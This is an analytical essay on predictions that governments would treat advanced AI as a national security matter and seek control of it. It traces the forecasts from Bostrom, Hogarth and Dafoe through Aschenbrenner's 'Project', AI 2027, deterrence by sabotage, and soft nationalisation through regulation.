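# The prediction that governments would treat advanced AI as a national security matter and seek control of it

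## What was predicted between 2014 and 2019

In the 2010s a small number of writers on the politics of artificial intelligence argued that governments would not leave the technology to the companies developing it. Once officials grasped what AI could do for armies, intelligence services and economies, they would treat it as a matter of national security, and some of them would try to take control of it. The precedent these writers reached for most often was nuclear physics, which went within a few years from open university science to a secret state monopoly. Those who went furthest had in mind *advanced AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change the military, economic or political power of states. (Texts of the period also speak of "transformative AI", or of "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.)

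Private companies already led the field at the time. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are now called *frontier developers*. Training produces a file of numbers, the *model weights*, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

A government can gain some control over a frontier developer without owning it. It can impose an *export control*, a legal limit on sending goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals, while the company continues to sell its product at home. In the United States, the president can also use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to direct private industry for national defence, for example by requiring a factory to fill a government order before its other customers' orders. *Nationalisation*, the transfer of a private company or its assets into state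 ownership, is a much larger step.

### Four claims

"Governments will take control of AI" is too vague to test, because a state can steer a company without owning it. The prediction covers at least four claims, and someone could consistently believe that governments will treat AI as a security matter, and even restrict it, while doubting that they will ever run it.

| Claim | Content | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
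|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Governments will treat advanced AI as a national security matter | Security officials take on standing responsibility for AI; leaders defend AI measures on security grounds; intelligence agencies follow the developers | Governments go on handling advanced AI as industrial, consumer or research policy after its capabilities are plain |
| Intervention | Governments will use state power to restrict or direct advanced AI | Binding measures with a security purpose, such as export bans, vetoes on takeovers or compulsory orders | Nothing beyond strategies, subsidies and voluntary promises, or binding rules that governments soon repeal |
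| Control | Governments will seek to own, run or command the leading AI projects | Nationalisation, a state project at the frontier, or an attempt to dictate what a leading developer trains and who may use it | States remain customers, regulators and minor investors while companies decide what to train |
| Centrality | Governments' decisions will come to matter more than companies' in how advanced AI is built and used | When a government and a developer want different things on a major question, the government gets its way | Companies set the pace, the design and the terms of release, and governments adjust |

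Some cases sit awkwardly in this scheme. A grant to an AI laboratory shows that a government cares about AI, but the grant restricts nobody, so on its own it does little for the intervention claim. A small state shareholding is weak evidence of control unless votes or vetoes come with it. Failed attempts, on the other hand, do count. The control claim concerns what governments will *seek*, and a ministry that tries to seize a laboratory and loses in court has still tried. (The loss in court would tell against the centrality claim instead.)

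Security scholars also use the word *securitisation* for the political process by which people come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. The word covers both recognition and intervention, but it seems better to separate them, since a government can sincerely call AI a security matter and then do nothing exceptional about it.

The claim that governments would seek control is also hard to test, because the writers who came closest to making it attached a condition. They expected governments to seek control once officials saw some project, or the technology as a whole, as decisive for national power. If no takeover happens, a defender of the claim can always reply that officials do not see it that way yet. A fair test would examine what governments do once their leaders state publicly that AI systems decisive for national power are near.

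### Atomic energy and encryption

Two older technologies show that some of the claims can be true without the others. All four were true of nuclear technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, passed a year after Hiroshima, gave the US government ownership of all fissile material in the country (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The act put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of both. Information about bomb design and the production of fissile material became secret by default, no matter who had worked it out. Companies still took part as contractors. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, on government property, producing what the government ordered.

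Congress also loosened the arrangement, letting private companies own and operate nuclear reactors under licence from 1954 and own the fuel from 1964. Government ownership shrank, but heavy restrictions remained, which shows that control can turn back into mere intervention.

For much of the 1990s, the US government classed strong encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the holder of a key can read them, as a munition. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, but anyone inside the United States could write, sell and use it. Software makers therefore shipped two versions, one with 128-bit keys for American customers and one with 40-bit keys for most foreign customers. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker trying every key faced 2<sup>88</sup> times as many with the domestic version as with the exported one.

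Officials saw encryption as a security matter and used state power to restrict it, but they never owned it. In 1993 the Clinton administration sought more control with the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones to which the government would have held spare keys. Hardly anyone bought it. By early 2000 the government had dropped most of the export limits, under pressure from companies that were losing foreign sales and from programmers who had published strong encryption code anyway. The government had intervened without gaining control, and on the centrality claim the companies and programmers won.

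Model weights can be copied as easily as encryption code, but training them takes large amounts of specialised hardware, which a state can count, tax, block at a border or seize. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) wrote that a trained algorithm is software and runs on far less computing power than its training required, but that the training itself demands hardware that may be beyond most companies and countries. He drew conclusions from this about how fast military AI would spread. The same two facts also affect how much of it a government could control.

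### Forecasts, advice and questions

People often cite an article by the political scientist Horowitz when discussing this prediction, but it makes a much more modest case. He considered only *narrow* AI, systems that do one constrained task such as playing Go or sorting images, because he thought these were most likely to affect armies over the following two decades. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon, and described two scenarios. If commercial research drives military AI, the technology will spread quickly and early adopters will gain little lasting advantage. If the important military uses need separate defence research, or if computing costs shut out all but the richest, early adopters will keep a lead. He did not choose between them, and called forecasts in this area "necessarily tentative".

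He was concerned throughout with whether armed forces could use AI that others invent. He doubted that the strongest forces would find this easy, because new technology threatens the people who run the existing branches. The Royal Navy, for example, invented the aircraft carrier but then used it to spot targets for battleships. His argument supports the recognition claim for military AI in general. It does not support the idea that states would take over developers, and his account of slow, defensive bureaucracies is, if anything, a reason to doubt the centrality claim.

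Much of the security writing of the period has the same scope. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes possible uses of AI in cyber defence, propaganda, sanctions enforcement and combat. It presents them as illustrations to help officials think about the subject.

Allen and Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, published by the Belfer Center in 2017, compared AI with four earlier technologies that had changed warfare (nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology) and argued that its effects on national security would be at least as large. They predicted that governments everywhere would consider extraordinary measures, and that some would enact them, "perhaps as radical as those considered in the early decades of nuclear weapons". Congress made the production of fissile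 material a government monopoly in 1946, so the forecast leaves room for state ownership of AI, though Allen and Chan did not specifically predict it. They also wrote "perhaps", and compared these measures with ones that had been "considered", many of which were never adopted, such as handing all dangerous atomic work to an international authority.

The report's recommendations were much more modest than its forecast. None of the eleven proposed that the US government take over a company. They included war games, more research money, dedicated AI safety organisations inside the defence and intelligence agencies, and a study of which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty. The report did argue that government must restrain commerce as well as promote it, citing the Nene, a jet engine that Britain let Rolls-Royce sell to the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Soviet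 engineers copied it, and the copy powered the MiG-15 fighters that Western pilots met over Korea. That is an argument for export controls, and so for the intervention claim. The report is best read as a forecast of recognition and intervention, with control as one possibility.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the full prediction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The book is about machines that far exceed humans in practically every intellectual field, and about an "intelligence explosion" in which a system might quickly improve itself to that level. Bostrom thought a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that it believed was close to an intelligence explosion. He thought a powerful state might also try to seize foreign projects through theft, threats or war. He expected intelligence agencies to start watching research groups if eminent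 scientists came to think that superintelligence was close, after which a state could quickly take over a promising project.

The forecast depends on officials noticing an intelligence explosion in time, and Bostrom questioned whether they would. Carrigan (2023), in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes the passage on this question, in which Bostrom remarks that intelligence agencies "do not appear to be looking very hard". Carrigan finds the passage politically naive, mainly because it treats technology firms as separate from the national security apparatus when they were already bound up with it. This is a fair criticism of the idea that a state would suddenly seize something foreign to it. It is less clear that this weakens the prediction, since a government that already works closely with a company may find the company easier to command.

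*AI Nationalism*, a June 2018 essay by the investor Hogarth, made the most explicit forecast of the period. Its "central prediction" was that continued rapid progress in machine learning would destabilise economies and armies and force governments to act. Hogarth expected AI policy to become the most important area of government policy, and expected states to protect their own AI companies, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He called nationalism a dangerous path and hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good, but he urged Britain to do more to protect its own companies in the meantime.

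Hogarth's essay is testable because it lists nine things a state can do to advance its interests in AI, roughly in order of how often governments had done them over the previous decade. The list starts with funding research and setting standards, moves through subsidising venture capital, investing directly in companies and buying from them, then covers blocking foreign acquisitions, investments and partnerships, and ends with nationalising key domestic AI companies. Hogarth believed there would be "a lot more activity at the bottom of the list" in the next few years. The bottom of the list includes both intervention and control, so many vetoed takeovers would bear him out even if no company were nationalised. His leading example involved control. He asked whether the British government should buy DeepMind, a London laboratory, from Google, which had acquired it for £400 million in 2014.

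Nearly every restriction on the list keeps foreigners from buying into a country's AI companies. The list omits export controls, which stop a country's companies from selling their products abroad. The nearest item is blocking partnerships. Hogarth also made a side prediction that the US would take no antitrust action against Google or Amazon, because Washington would care more about its strength against China. But the Justice Department sued Google in 2020 and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023. Governments have other aims too, so predicting policy from great-power rivalry alone can go wrong.

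Hogarth also stated more plainly than anyone else the claim that governments would be central. He wrote that with nuclear technology and with oil, governments "became primary actors and remain so today". But the US government owned the bomb programme, whereas American oil companies stayed private, and Hogarth himself quotes the historian Daniel Yergin on how Washington swung between championing them and attacking them. The oil parallel therefore suggests a future in which states matter enormously but companies remain in private hands. To show how fast governments can move, he cited the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, which by his figures went from no employees in 1941 to more than 100,000 within three years. He thought states were slow to start moving but had great momentum once they did. Not everyone in the field agreed that states would end up dominant,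 and Jade Leung's 2019 doctoral thesis made a case for the companies.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda, is the most cautious of these texts about control and the most directly concerned with advanced AI. Allan Dafoe, then head of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, described advanced AI as systems substantially more capable and dangerous than those of 2018. In the abstract, he promises "an enumeration of the questions that could be pivotal", and most of his discussion of state control consists of questions. He asks how likely states are to treat AI research as a security matter before transformative systems arrive, what legal tools a state could use to close off AI companies and control them, and when the state would and should step in.

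Alongside the questions, Dafoe made a few statements with varying degrees of confidence. He wrote that if officials come to see general AI as vital to their country's army or economy, they might try to take charge of the research, shut outsiders out of it and treat it as a security matter, but he called this only "possible". He called it "plausible" that the national security perspective could become dominant. His firmest statement is in the section on international political economy, which deals with countries competing for the wealth AI creates. He said that analysis applies while AI brings no strategic military benefit, because once it does, the logic of security "will likely dominate, or at least heavily shape, economic considerations". This is a forecast of how governments will think. He described state control only as possible, so citing the agenda as a prediction of state takeover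 without that qualifier would overstate his claim.

Dafoe also differed from Bostrom, who imagined scientists convincing agencies of AI's importance to security. He pointed instead to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. American intelligence knew about the Soviet programme beforehand, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch did not matter much. It failed, and within months Washington had reorganised its technology policy and founded ARPA, the defence research agency now called DARPA. On this account, a government may come to treat AI as a security matter because voters are frightened, while its own experts remain calm.

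Several of these writers read each other's work or had colleagues in common, so their forecasts were not fully independent. Dafoe cites Hogarth's essay for the term "AI nationalism" and puts Horowitz's article on his reading list. He also thanks Bostrom, whose institute housed his centre. Hogarth thanks Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at the same centre, and Michael Page, whom Dafoe thanks too. That several of them mention the Manhattan Project is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had thought of it separately. Some people in these discussions worried about the effect of the talk itself, and in 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a paper on the risks of describing AI as a race.

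### What governments had already done by 2019

By 2018 the prediction that governments would treat AI as a national security matter was close to a description of what they were already doing, at least for AI in general. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a national plan for AI research, one of three reports it issued on AI (Kania, *Battlefield Singularity*, 2017). The Chinese government answered on 20 July 2017 with a strategy for taking the lead in AI by 2030 (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, 2018). Less than two months later Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Researchers at Dafoe's centre judged that Beijing had made AI a top-level strategic priority (Dafoe, *GovAI Annual Report 2018*, 2018). By the spring of 2019 Canada, France and India also had national AI strategies (New Statesman, 2019). The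 US Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which sent Congress an *Interim Report* that November with suggestions for immediate action.

Bostrom deserves more credit here than the later writers, because in 2014 hardly any of this existed. By 2019, however, officials had recognised AI's value mainly as a military tool and an industry. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, used image recognition to sort drone footage. It was still unclear whether governments would see the most capable general systems as a security problem in their own right.

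Governments had also begun to intervene, mostly by restricting foreign takeovers. Hogarth kept a chronology of these cases, and his June 2018 prediction of more vetoes extended the trend it showed. In 2016 Germany failed to prevent a Chinese company from buying Kuka, a maker of industrial robots, for €4.5 billion. Through 2017 the United States increasingly used CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to stop Chinese purchases of technology companies. In January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and in March President Trump blocked a $117 billion bid for the chip designer Qualcomm.

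Export controls on AI were at an early stage. In August 2018 Congress ordered the executive branch to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" for export control, and that November the Commerce Department put AI on a list of candidates and asked for public comments. In October 2019 the department barred American firms from supplying several Chinese AI companies, including the face-recognition firm SenseTime, without a licence. It cited the surveillance and repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. It did not cite a fear that Chinese AI would overtake American AI, which is the motive the forecasts describe.

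Governments were also spending money on AI, but less than the talk of a race suggests. Hogarth put the US government's unclassified spending on AI research at $1.2 billion in 2016, and cited an estimate that the largest technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI that year. China was the exception, with a state fund for semiconductors that started in 2014 at 138 billion yuan, about $22 billion.

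Forecasters who expected governments to seek control of advanced AI had almost no precedents to extrapolate from. Hogarth's chronology contains no nationalisation of an AI company, and the closest example in his essay is discussion of the Chinese government taking 1% "special management shares" in the country's technology firms. The one open clash of the period in the United States was over Google's work for the Pentagon on Project Maven. More than 4,000 Google employees protested against the work in 2018, Google decided not to renew the contract, and the Pentagon did not force it to.

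## The case that governments will take over advanced AI

Most of the writers of the 2010s treated state control of AI as a possibility. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that it would come within about four years in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays (Aschenbrenner 2024). He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people until the company dismissed him that April. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which OpenAI considered a leak. The New Atlantis, in *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. The fund gives him a reason to persuade people that AI will soon be enormously valuable, but no obvious reason to persuade them that the government will take it over.

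### From superintelligence to a state project

Aschenbrenner draws his political conclusion in a chapter called *The Project*, where he calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. He bases this on four premises, about military power, secrecy, China and how governments behave.

He expects superintelligence to determine who wins wars. It would design new weapons and break into an enemy's computers, and once it took over AI research it might make a decade's progress in a year. A lead of a few months could then be decisive, and the whole American arsenal would probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.

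Leopold Aschenbrenner also thinks companies cannot keep advanced AI from a determined foreign intelligence service. Keeping Chinese spies out would take extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, work inside secure government rooms and physical protection of the data centres, and he doubts a private company could manage this alone. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes his warning that without better barriers key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He thinks security alone makes a government project necessary. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already, though outsiders can hardly check this claim.

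The premise about China depends partly on the one about secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks China is still in the race and will probably launch a formidable effort of its own, but theft would let it catch up overnight. If American laboratories became harder to steal from, China would be further behind and the US government would have less reason to panic.

Finally, Aschenbrenner believes that no government will leave a weapon like superintelligence in private hands. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance arrangements of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.) Much of this is an argument about who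 *should* control superintelligence, but Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction that officials will reason this way once they see what is coming, whatever libertarians think.

He expects them to see it late and then move fast, as in March 2020, when the United States went from playing down Covid to shutting down the country and spending trillions within weeks. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. He predicted that around 2026 or 2027 everyone in Washington would be asking whether America needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected the project itself in 2027 or 2028, though in one place he allowed for late 2026, and he expected superintelligence by 2030. One congressional commission recommended such a project as early as November 2024.

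Aschenbrenner is less specific about the project's form than about its date. He writes that it could be literal nationalisation, but he expects something smoother. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, cloud companies and the government would join them in a common venture, Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He compares this to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Such an arrangement would still count as government control, because although private shareholders own Lockheed, the Pentagon decides which fighter it wants and Washington decides which foreign governments may buy it. If the government merely became a large customer with strict security rules, the prediction of control would be wrong, but Aschenbrenner's phrase "in some form" makes it too easy to count that outcome as a correct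 prediction.

### What makes a technology strategic

Military importance does not by itself bring the state in. Armies need boots, and they buy them. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to say exactly what else a technology must have before it deserves attention from the top of government. They proposed a formula:

**Strategic level = Importance × Externality × Nationalization**

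*Importance* is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An *externality* is a benefit or harm to people other than those making the decision, so companies, or separate branches of the armed forces, give it too little attention. *Nationalization* here means how much the externality helps or hurts one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

The three factors multiply, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it scores close to zero on externality. ITER, the 35-nation fusion experiment, is important and far too expensive for any company, but its results will spread to every country, so it fails on rivalry. Aircraft engines score well on all three. China's defence firms still trail the leading engine makers even with state support, because the research is costly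 and the skills take a long time to learn.

Aircraft engines illustrate what Ding and Dafoe call the *cumulative* logic, in which early leaders become hard to catch. Their *infrastructure* logic applies to technologies such as the railway, which benefit the whole economy while their builders capture only part of the gain. Their *dependency* logic applies when a country relies on a few suppliers whom an enemy could cut off. In the First World War, for example, the British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives.

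Chips fit the formula easily. Ding and Dafoe list integrated circuits as a dependency case from 1980 onwards, and the chips that train frontier models are an even clearer example, since very few companies can make them and they have no substitute. A company that buys all its chips from one foreign supplier saves money, but its whole country bears the risk that the supply will be cut off.

Frontier models are harder to score. Ding and Dafoe thought the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI, because its benefits spread so widely that private investors would underinvest. That looks less persuasive for frontier models now that private investors have put in so much. The risk of theft is a stronger argument for underinvestment. If spies copy a company's weights, the company loses some business but its country may lose a military lead, so the company will spend less on security than the country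 would want. The rivalry term depends on who gets the models. Publishing a model's weights spreads any advantage to every country at once, while export restrictions keep more of it at home.

So the formula gives some support to Aschenbrenner's point about secrecy, but it does not imply a takeover. A government that owned the developer would bear all the harm from a theft and so have a strong reason to prevent it. But it could also impose security standards or pay for guards without owning the developer. Ding and Dafoe say that even nuclear weapons can score low on externality, because states already take full responsibility for them. They also warn against moving straight from finding that an asset is strategic to choosing a policy for it.

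Their theory concerns what leaders *should* treat as strategic, and their historical examples suggest that leaders often get it wrong. In 1986 the US government declared the entire machine-tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries, although many of the tools were standard models that several countries made. The Pentagon overlooked Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre it needed for missiles and rockets, until the company announced in November 1988 that it was closing. Anyone who uses the formula to predict what governments will do has to assume that leaders have become better at judging what is strategic.

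### How a takeover might happen

Two texts from 2025 describe a takeover in more detail. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a forecast. It tells the story month by month, with two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Lawfare podcast that each step was the group's best guess at what would most likely happen next.

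In the story, China moves first because it is behind. In mid-2026 its leader starts nationalising Chinese AI research, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a collective led by DeepCent. The collective soon has almost half of China's AI computing power and over 80% of the country's new chips, which go to a giant data centre at a nuclear power plant.

The American government gets involved more gradually. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a system that can hack nearly as well as the best humans. Someone in the cabinet suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers, who come from the technology industry, tell him it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract instead. Then China steals the weights, and the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's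 security team. By May, everyone working on the models needs a security clearance. By August the government is wiretapping employees and has a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act to seize trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

AI 2027 has two endings. In the more hopeful one, according to the scenario's summary, the United States combines its leading AI projects, and a committee of company executives and government officials ends up controlling a superintelligence. The government considers formal nationalisation but postpones it, and gets its share of control through contracts, staffing and emergency powers.

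*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar legal route, based on the president's power under the Defense Production Act to control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. If the president directed enough chips to a government project, nobody else could train a frontier model. The effect would be close to nationalisation, though no company would change owners. Read literally, the act appears to allow this, but experts dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

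*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines a "US National Project" in which the US government races to build advanced AI and uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. MIRI is a nonprofit that thinks building superintelligence soon would probably cause human extinction. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep the technology from terrorists, retain control of its own AI systems, turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone inside the project from seizing power. The team rates the risk of misuse as low, because few people would have access, but the risks of war, loss of control and lasting bad government as high. It wants an internationally agreed halt instead.

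The MIRI team does not say a national project will happen, but it argues that the present arrangement of private companies and light regulation cannot last, because governments will get more involved as AI becomes important to armies and economies. This argument amounts to the recognition claim and perhaps the intervention claim. The scenarios add less independent support for the control claim than their number suggests, since the MIRI team took its national project from stories by Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. *AI 2027* describes its forecast as much less certain after 2026. Its story puts the first superhuman AI programmer in March 2027, but its writers' own median dates ranged from 2028 to 2030.

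### From involvement to command

Aschenbrenner's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that the government will intervene in advanced AI to the claim that the government will run it. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration effectively forced two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market on security grounds. The government clearly intervened, but Anthropic still owned the models afterwards.

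The argument from secrecy has a similar gap. Even if no company can keep out Chinese intelligence by itself, the government could provide guards, clearances and counter-intelligence officers, as in *AI 2027*, while the company went on deciding what to train. State projects also leak. Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Even *America's Superintelligence Project*, which favours much deeper government involvement, concedes that a national project would be hard to secure.

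The military premise depends on speed. Kannegieter (2024), writing for Lawfare, objected that Aschenbrenner's claims about the imminence of AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Ding and Dafoe expected AI to take decades to spread through the economy if it followed earlier general-purpose technologies, in which case a lead of a few months would matter little. Aschenbrenner could answer that a cyberweapon does not have to spread through an economy to disable a power grid. The disagreement is about whether AI systems will soon speed up AI research dramatically. If they do not, the state will have years to build up rules and contracts, and will never have to choose between taking over and losing.

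A close rival gives a government reasons both to act and to hold back. It makes theft more dangerous, but it also makes disruption more harmful, because merging several competing companies and moving their staff to a secure site could use up the months of lead that the government wants to protect. The advisers in *AI 2027* who warn against harming the companies that produce the advances therefore have a reasonable argument, although they also have a financial interest in making it.

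### The atomic bomb project as a model

Aschenbrenner uses the Manhattan Project mainly as Hogarth did, to show how a slow government can suddenly speed up. Albert Einstein's letter about the bomb reached President Roosevelt in 1939, and Roosevelt set up a committee. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get $6,000 for his research. When the British concluded in 1941 that a bomb was possible, the American committee ignored their report for months, and the full effort began only that December. The example is fair as a lesson about timing, and it is a useful reminder that a government's inaction now doesn't prove it won't act later.

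The Manhattan Project works much less well as a model of a takeover, because in 1941 there was no nuclear industry to take over. DuPont built and ran the wartime plutonium works at Hanford for a fee of one dollar and left the business soon after the war. Frontier AI already has customers all over the world, and its owners are very keen to stay in the business. *Soft Nationalization*, which expects state control to grow over companies that stay private, calls the Manhattan Project model unrealistic for this reason, citing more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, adds that the government planned, scheduled and coordinated both the bomb and the Apollo programme, and that no public body does anything comparable for AGI.

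Money is the most important difference. The physicists needed the government because nobody else would pay for the bomb. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. AI companies have raised their own money, partly by selling their products, and a government that took the best models off the market would lose the revenue that pays for the next ones. Ding and Dafoe describe a similar problem with chip-making equipment, where American firms had about half the world market. Export controls would give Washington leverage over China but would also shift sales to European and Japanese competitors.

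Aschenbrenner partly answers this by predicting that the state will reserve only the most powerful systems and their military uses, leaving companies to pursue civilian applications once the danger has passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. But Boeing's bombers came before its airliner, whereas the government would have to pull the most advanced AI models out of a commercial business that was already running. Aschenbrenner also assumes that the next data centres will cost trillions, which Congress will have to provide. The analogy improves only if investors cannot or will not pay for them, because the companies would then need the state much as the physicists did.

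Two American cases are better precedents for seizing an existing industry. In December 1917 President Wilson took control of the railways, which were failing to cope with wartime traffic. The government ran them until 1920 and paid the owners, who kept their property. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Both cases suggest that a government can want to run a private industry in an emergency without wanting to own it. They also suggest that a takeover of AI companies would be more likely to last if Congress voted for it, which Aschenbrenner expects, than if the president ordered it alone.

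### Would a rival allow it?

Even a takeover that was legal and affordable might provoke an attack. AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, imagine a Manhattan Project for superintelligence as a compound in the American desert, full of chips that the government has obtained under the Defense Production Act. Satellites could easily spot it, and a large share of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would try to stop the project before it finished, because an AI that the Americans lost control of would endanger everyone, and one they did control would leave China at their mercy.

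A rival state could begin by spying, then turn to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data. It could then openly attack the cooling systems or power plants, first by hacking and, as a last resort, with missiles. Burying the data centre would not help much, because insiders and hackers could still get in, and construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the great powers are already in a standoff like nuclear deterrence, in which each can wreck any rival's bid for dominance. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

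This is mainly an argument that a takeover would be unwise, and governments sometimes do unwise things. It counts against the prediction only if leaders foresee the danger and hold back. The argument also applies to private projects, since China would have as much to fear from a company's superintelligence as from a government's. A company would be an easier target, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most of them. The threat of sabotage is therefore also a reason for the state to step in and protect the laboratories.

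The MIRI team doubts that such a standoff would be stable. Each side must be able to see and damage the other's projects. This is plausible while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but it may not remain so. Security would also have to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep the weights from terrorists but weak enough to let rival states spy on and sabotage the projects. In *AI 2027*, the Americans try to sabotage DeepCent after the theft but fail to do serious damage because China has already cut its main data centre off from outside networks.

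The historical record of preventive attack is mixed too. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States both have them, so each would have to think hard before bombing the other's data centres. Covert sabotage is more plausible, especially since training runs often fail on their own and a government might never learn that it had been attacked. A government that feared sabotage would have good reason to avoid building a conspicuous compound in the desert and to work quietly through existing companies and data centres.

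## The case that control will grow without state ownership

In August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, Cheng and Katzke of the think tank Convergence Analysis published a rival forecast in *Soft Nationalization*. They agreed with him that American companies lead the field, that AI will matter for weapons and cyberwar, and that the US government is determined to stay ahead of China. But they expected the government to meet its security aims one measure at a time, with a reporting rule after one scare, a ban on some foreign customers after the next, and background checks on staff after a theft. The companies would stay privately owned, while officials decided more and more of what they did. Cheng and Katzke call this *soft nationalisation*, and think the government would take full ownership only as a last resort.

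Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of measures, most of which range from mild to severe. Government involvement in management, for example, could range from appointing an official adviser to choosing the executives, as happened at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. They use three invented stories to show how the measures might combine, but don't claim that any of them is likely. In the first, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers, and the US government restricts where key researchers may work and travel. In the second, set in 2029, China builds swarms of autonomous drones, and the US government puts its own representatives on developers' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. The government buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, when it acquires a biotech start-up whose software can design viruses.

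### Owning a company and controlling what it does

Cheng and Katzke give political, practical and legal reasons for doubting full nationalisation. American policymakers have favoured private competition since the 1980s and credit it with the country's lead in AI, so they would fear that ending competition would lose that lead. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion in 2024, and a government would find it very hard to separate their AI laboratories from their other businesses. A complete takeover might also have to include the chip designer Nvidia, then worth $3 trillion. Shareholders would challenge nationalisation in court.

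The entanglement argument works for Google but much less well for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI. The argument about free-market beliefs is much weaker now that a Republican president has acquired more federal shareholdings than any previous administration, as CBS News reports in *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

One reason to expect control without state ownership is that ownership would add little to what the government wants. Cheng and Katzke think officials care mainly about cyber operations, weapons and keeping the technology from China. A government can get what it wants in each of these areas and still leave the company to run its commercial business. Ownership doesn't guarantee control either. A state could hold every share in a developer and still depend on a few hundred researchers who understand the models and are free to resign.

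Without state ownership, control depends on who holds the model weights, who may use the model, and who decides when to release it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) takes this view and concludes that soft nationalisation is "already underway" in the United States. It predicts that the government will first demand information, then require its permission for some releases and training runs, and then draw the developers into classified work and secure facilities. It sees outright nationalisation as a serious option only if these steps failed, or after a crisis.

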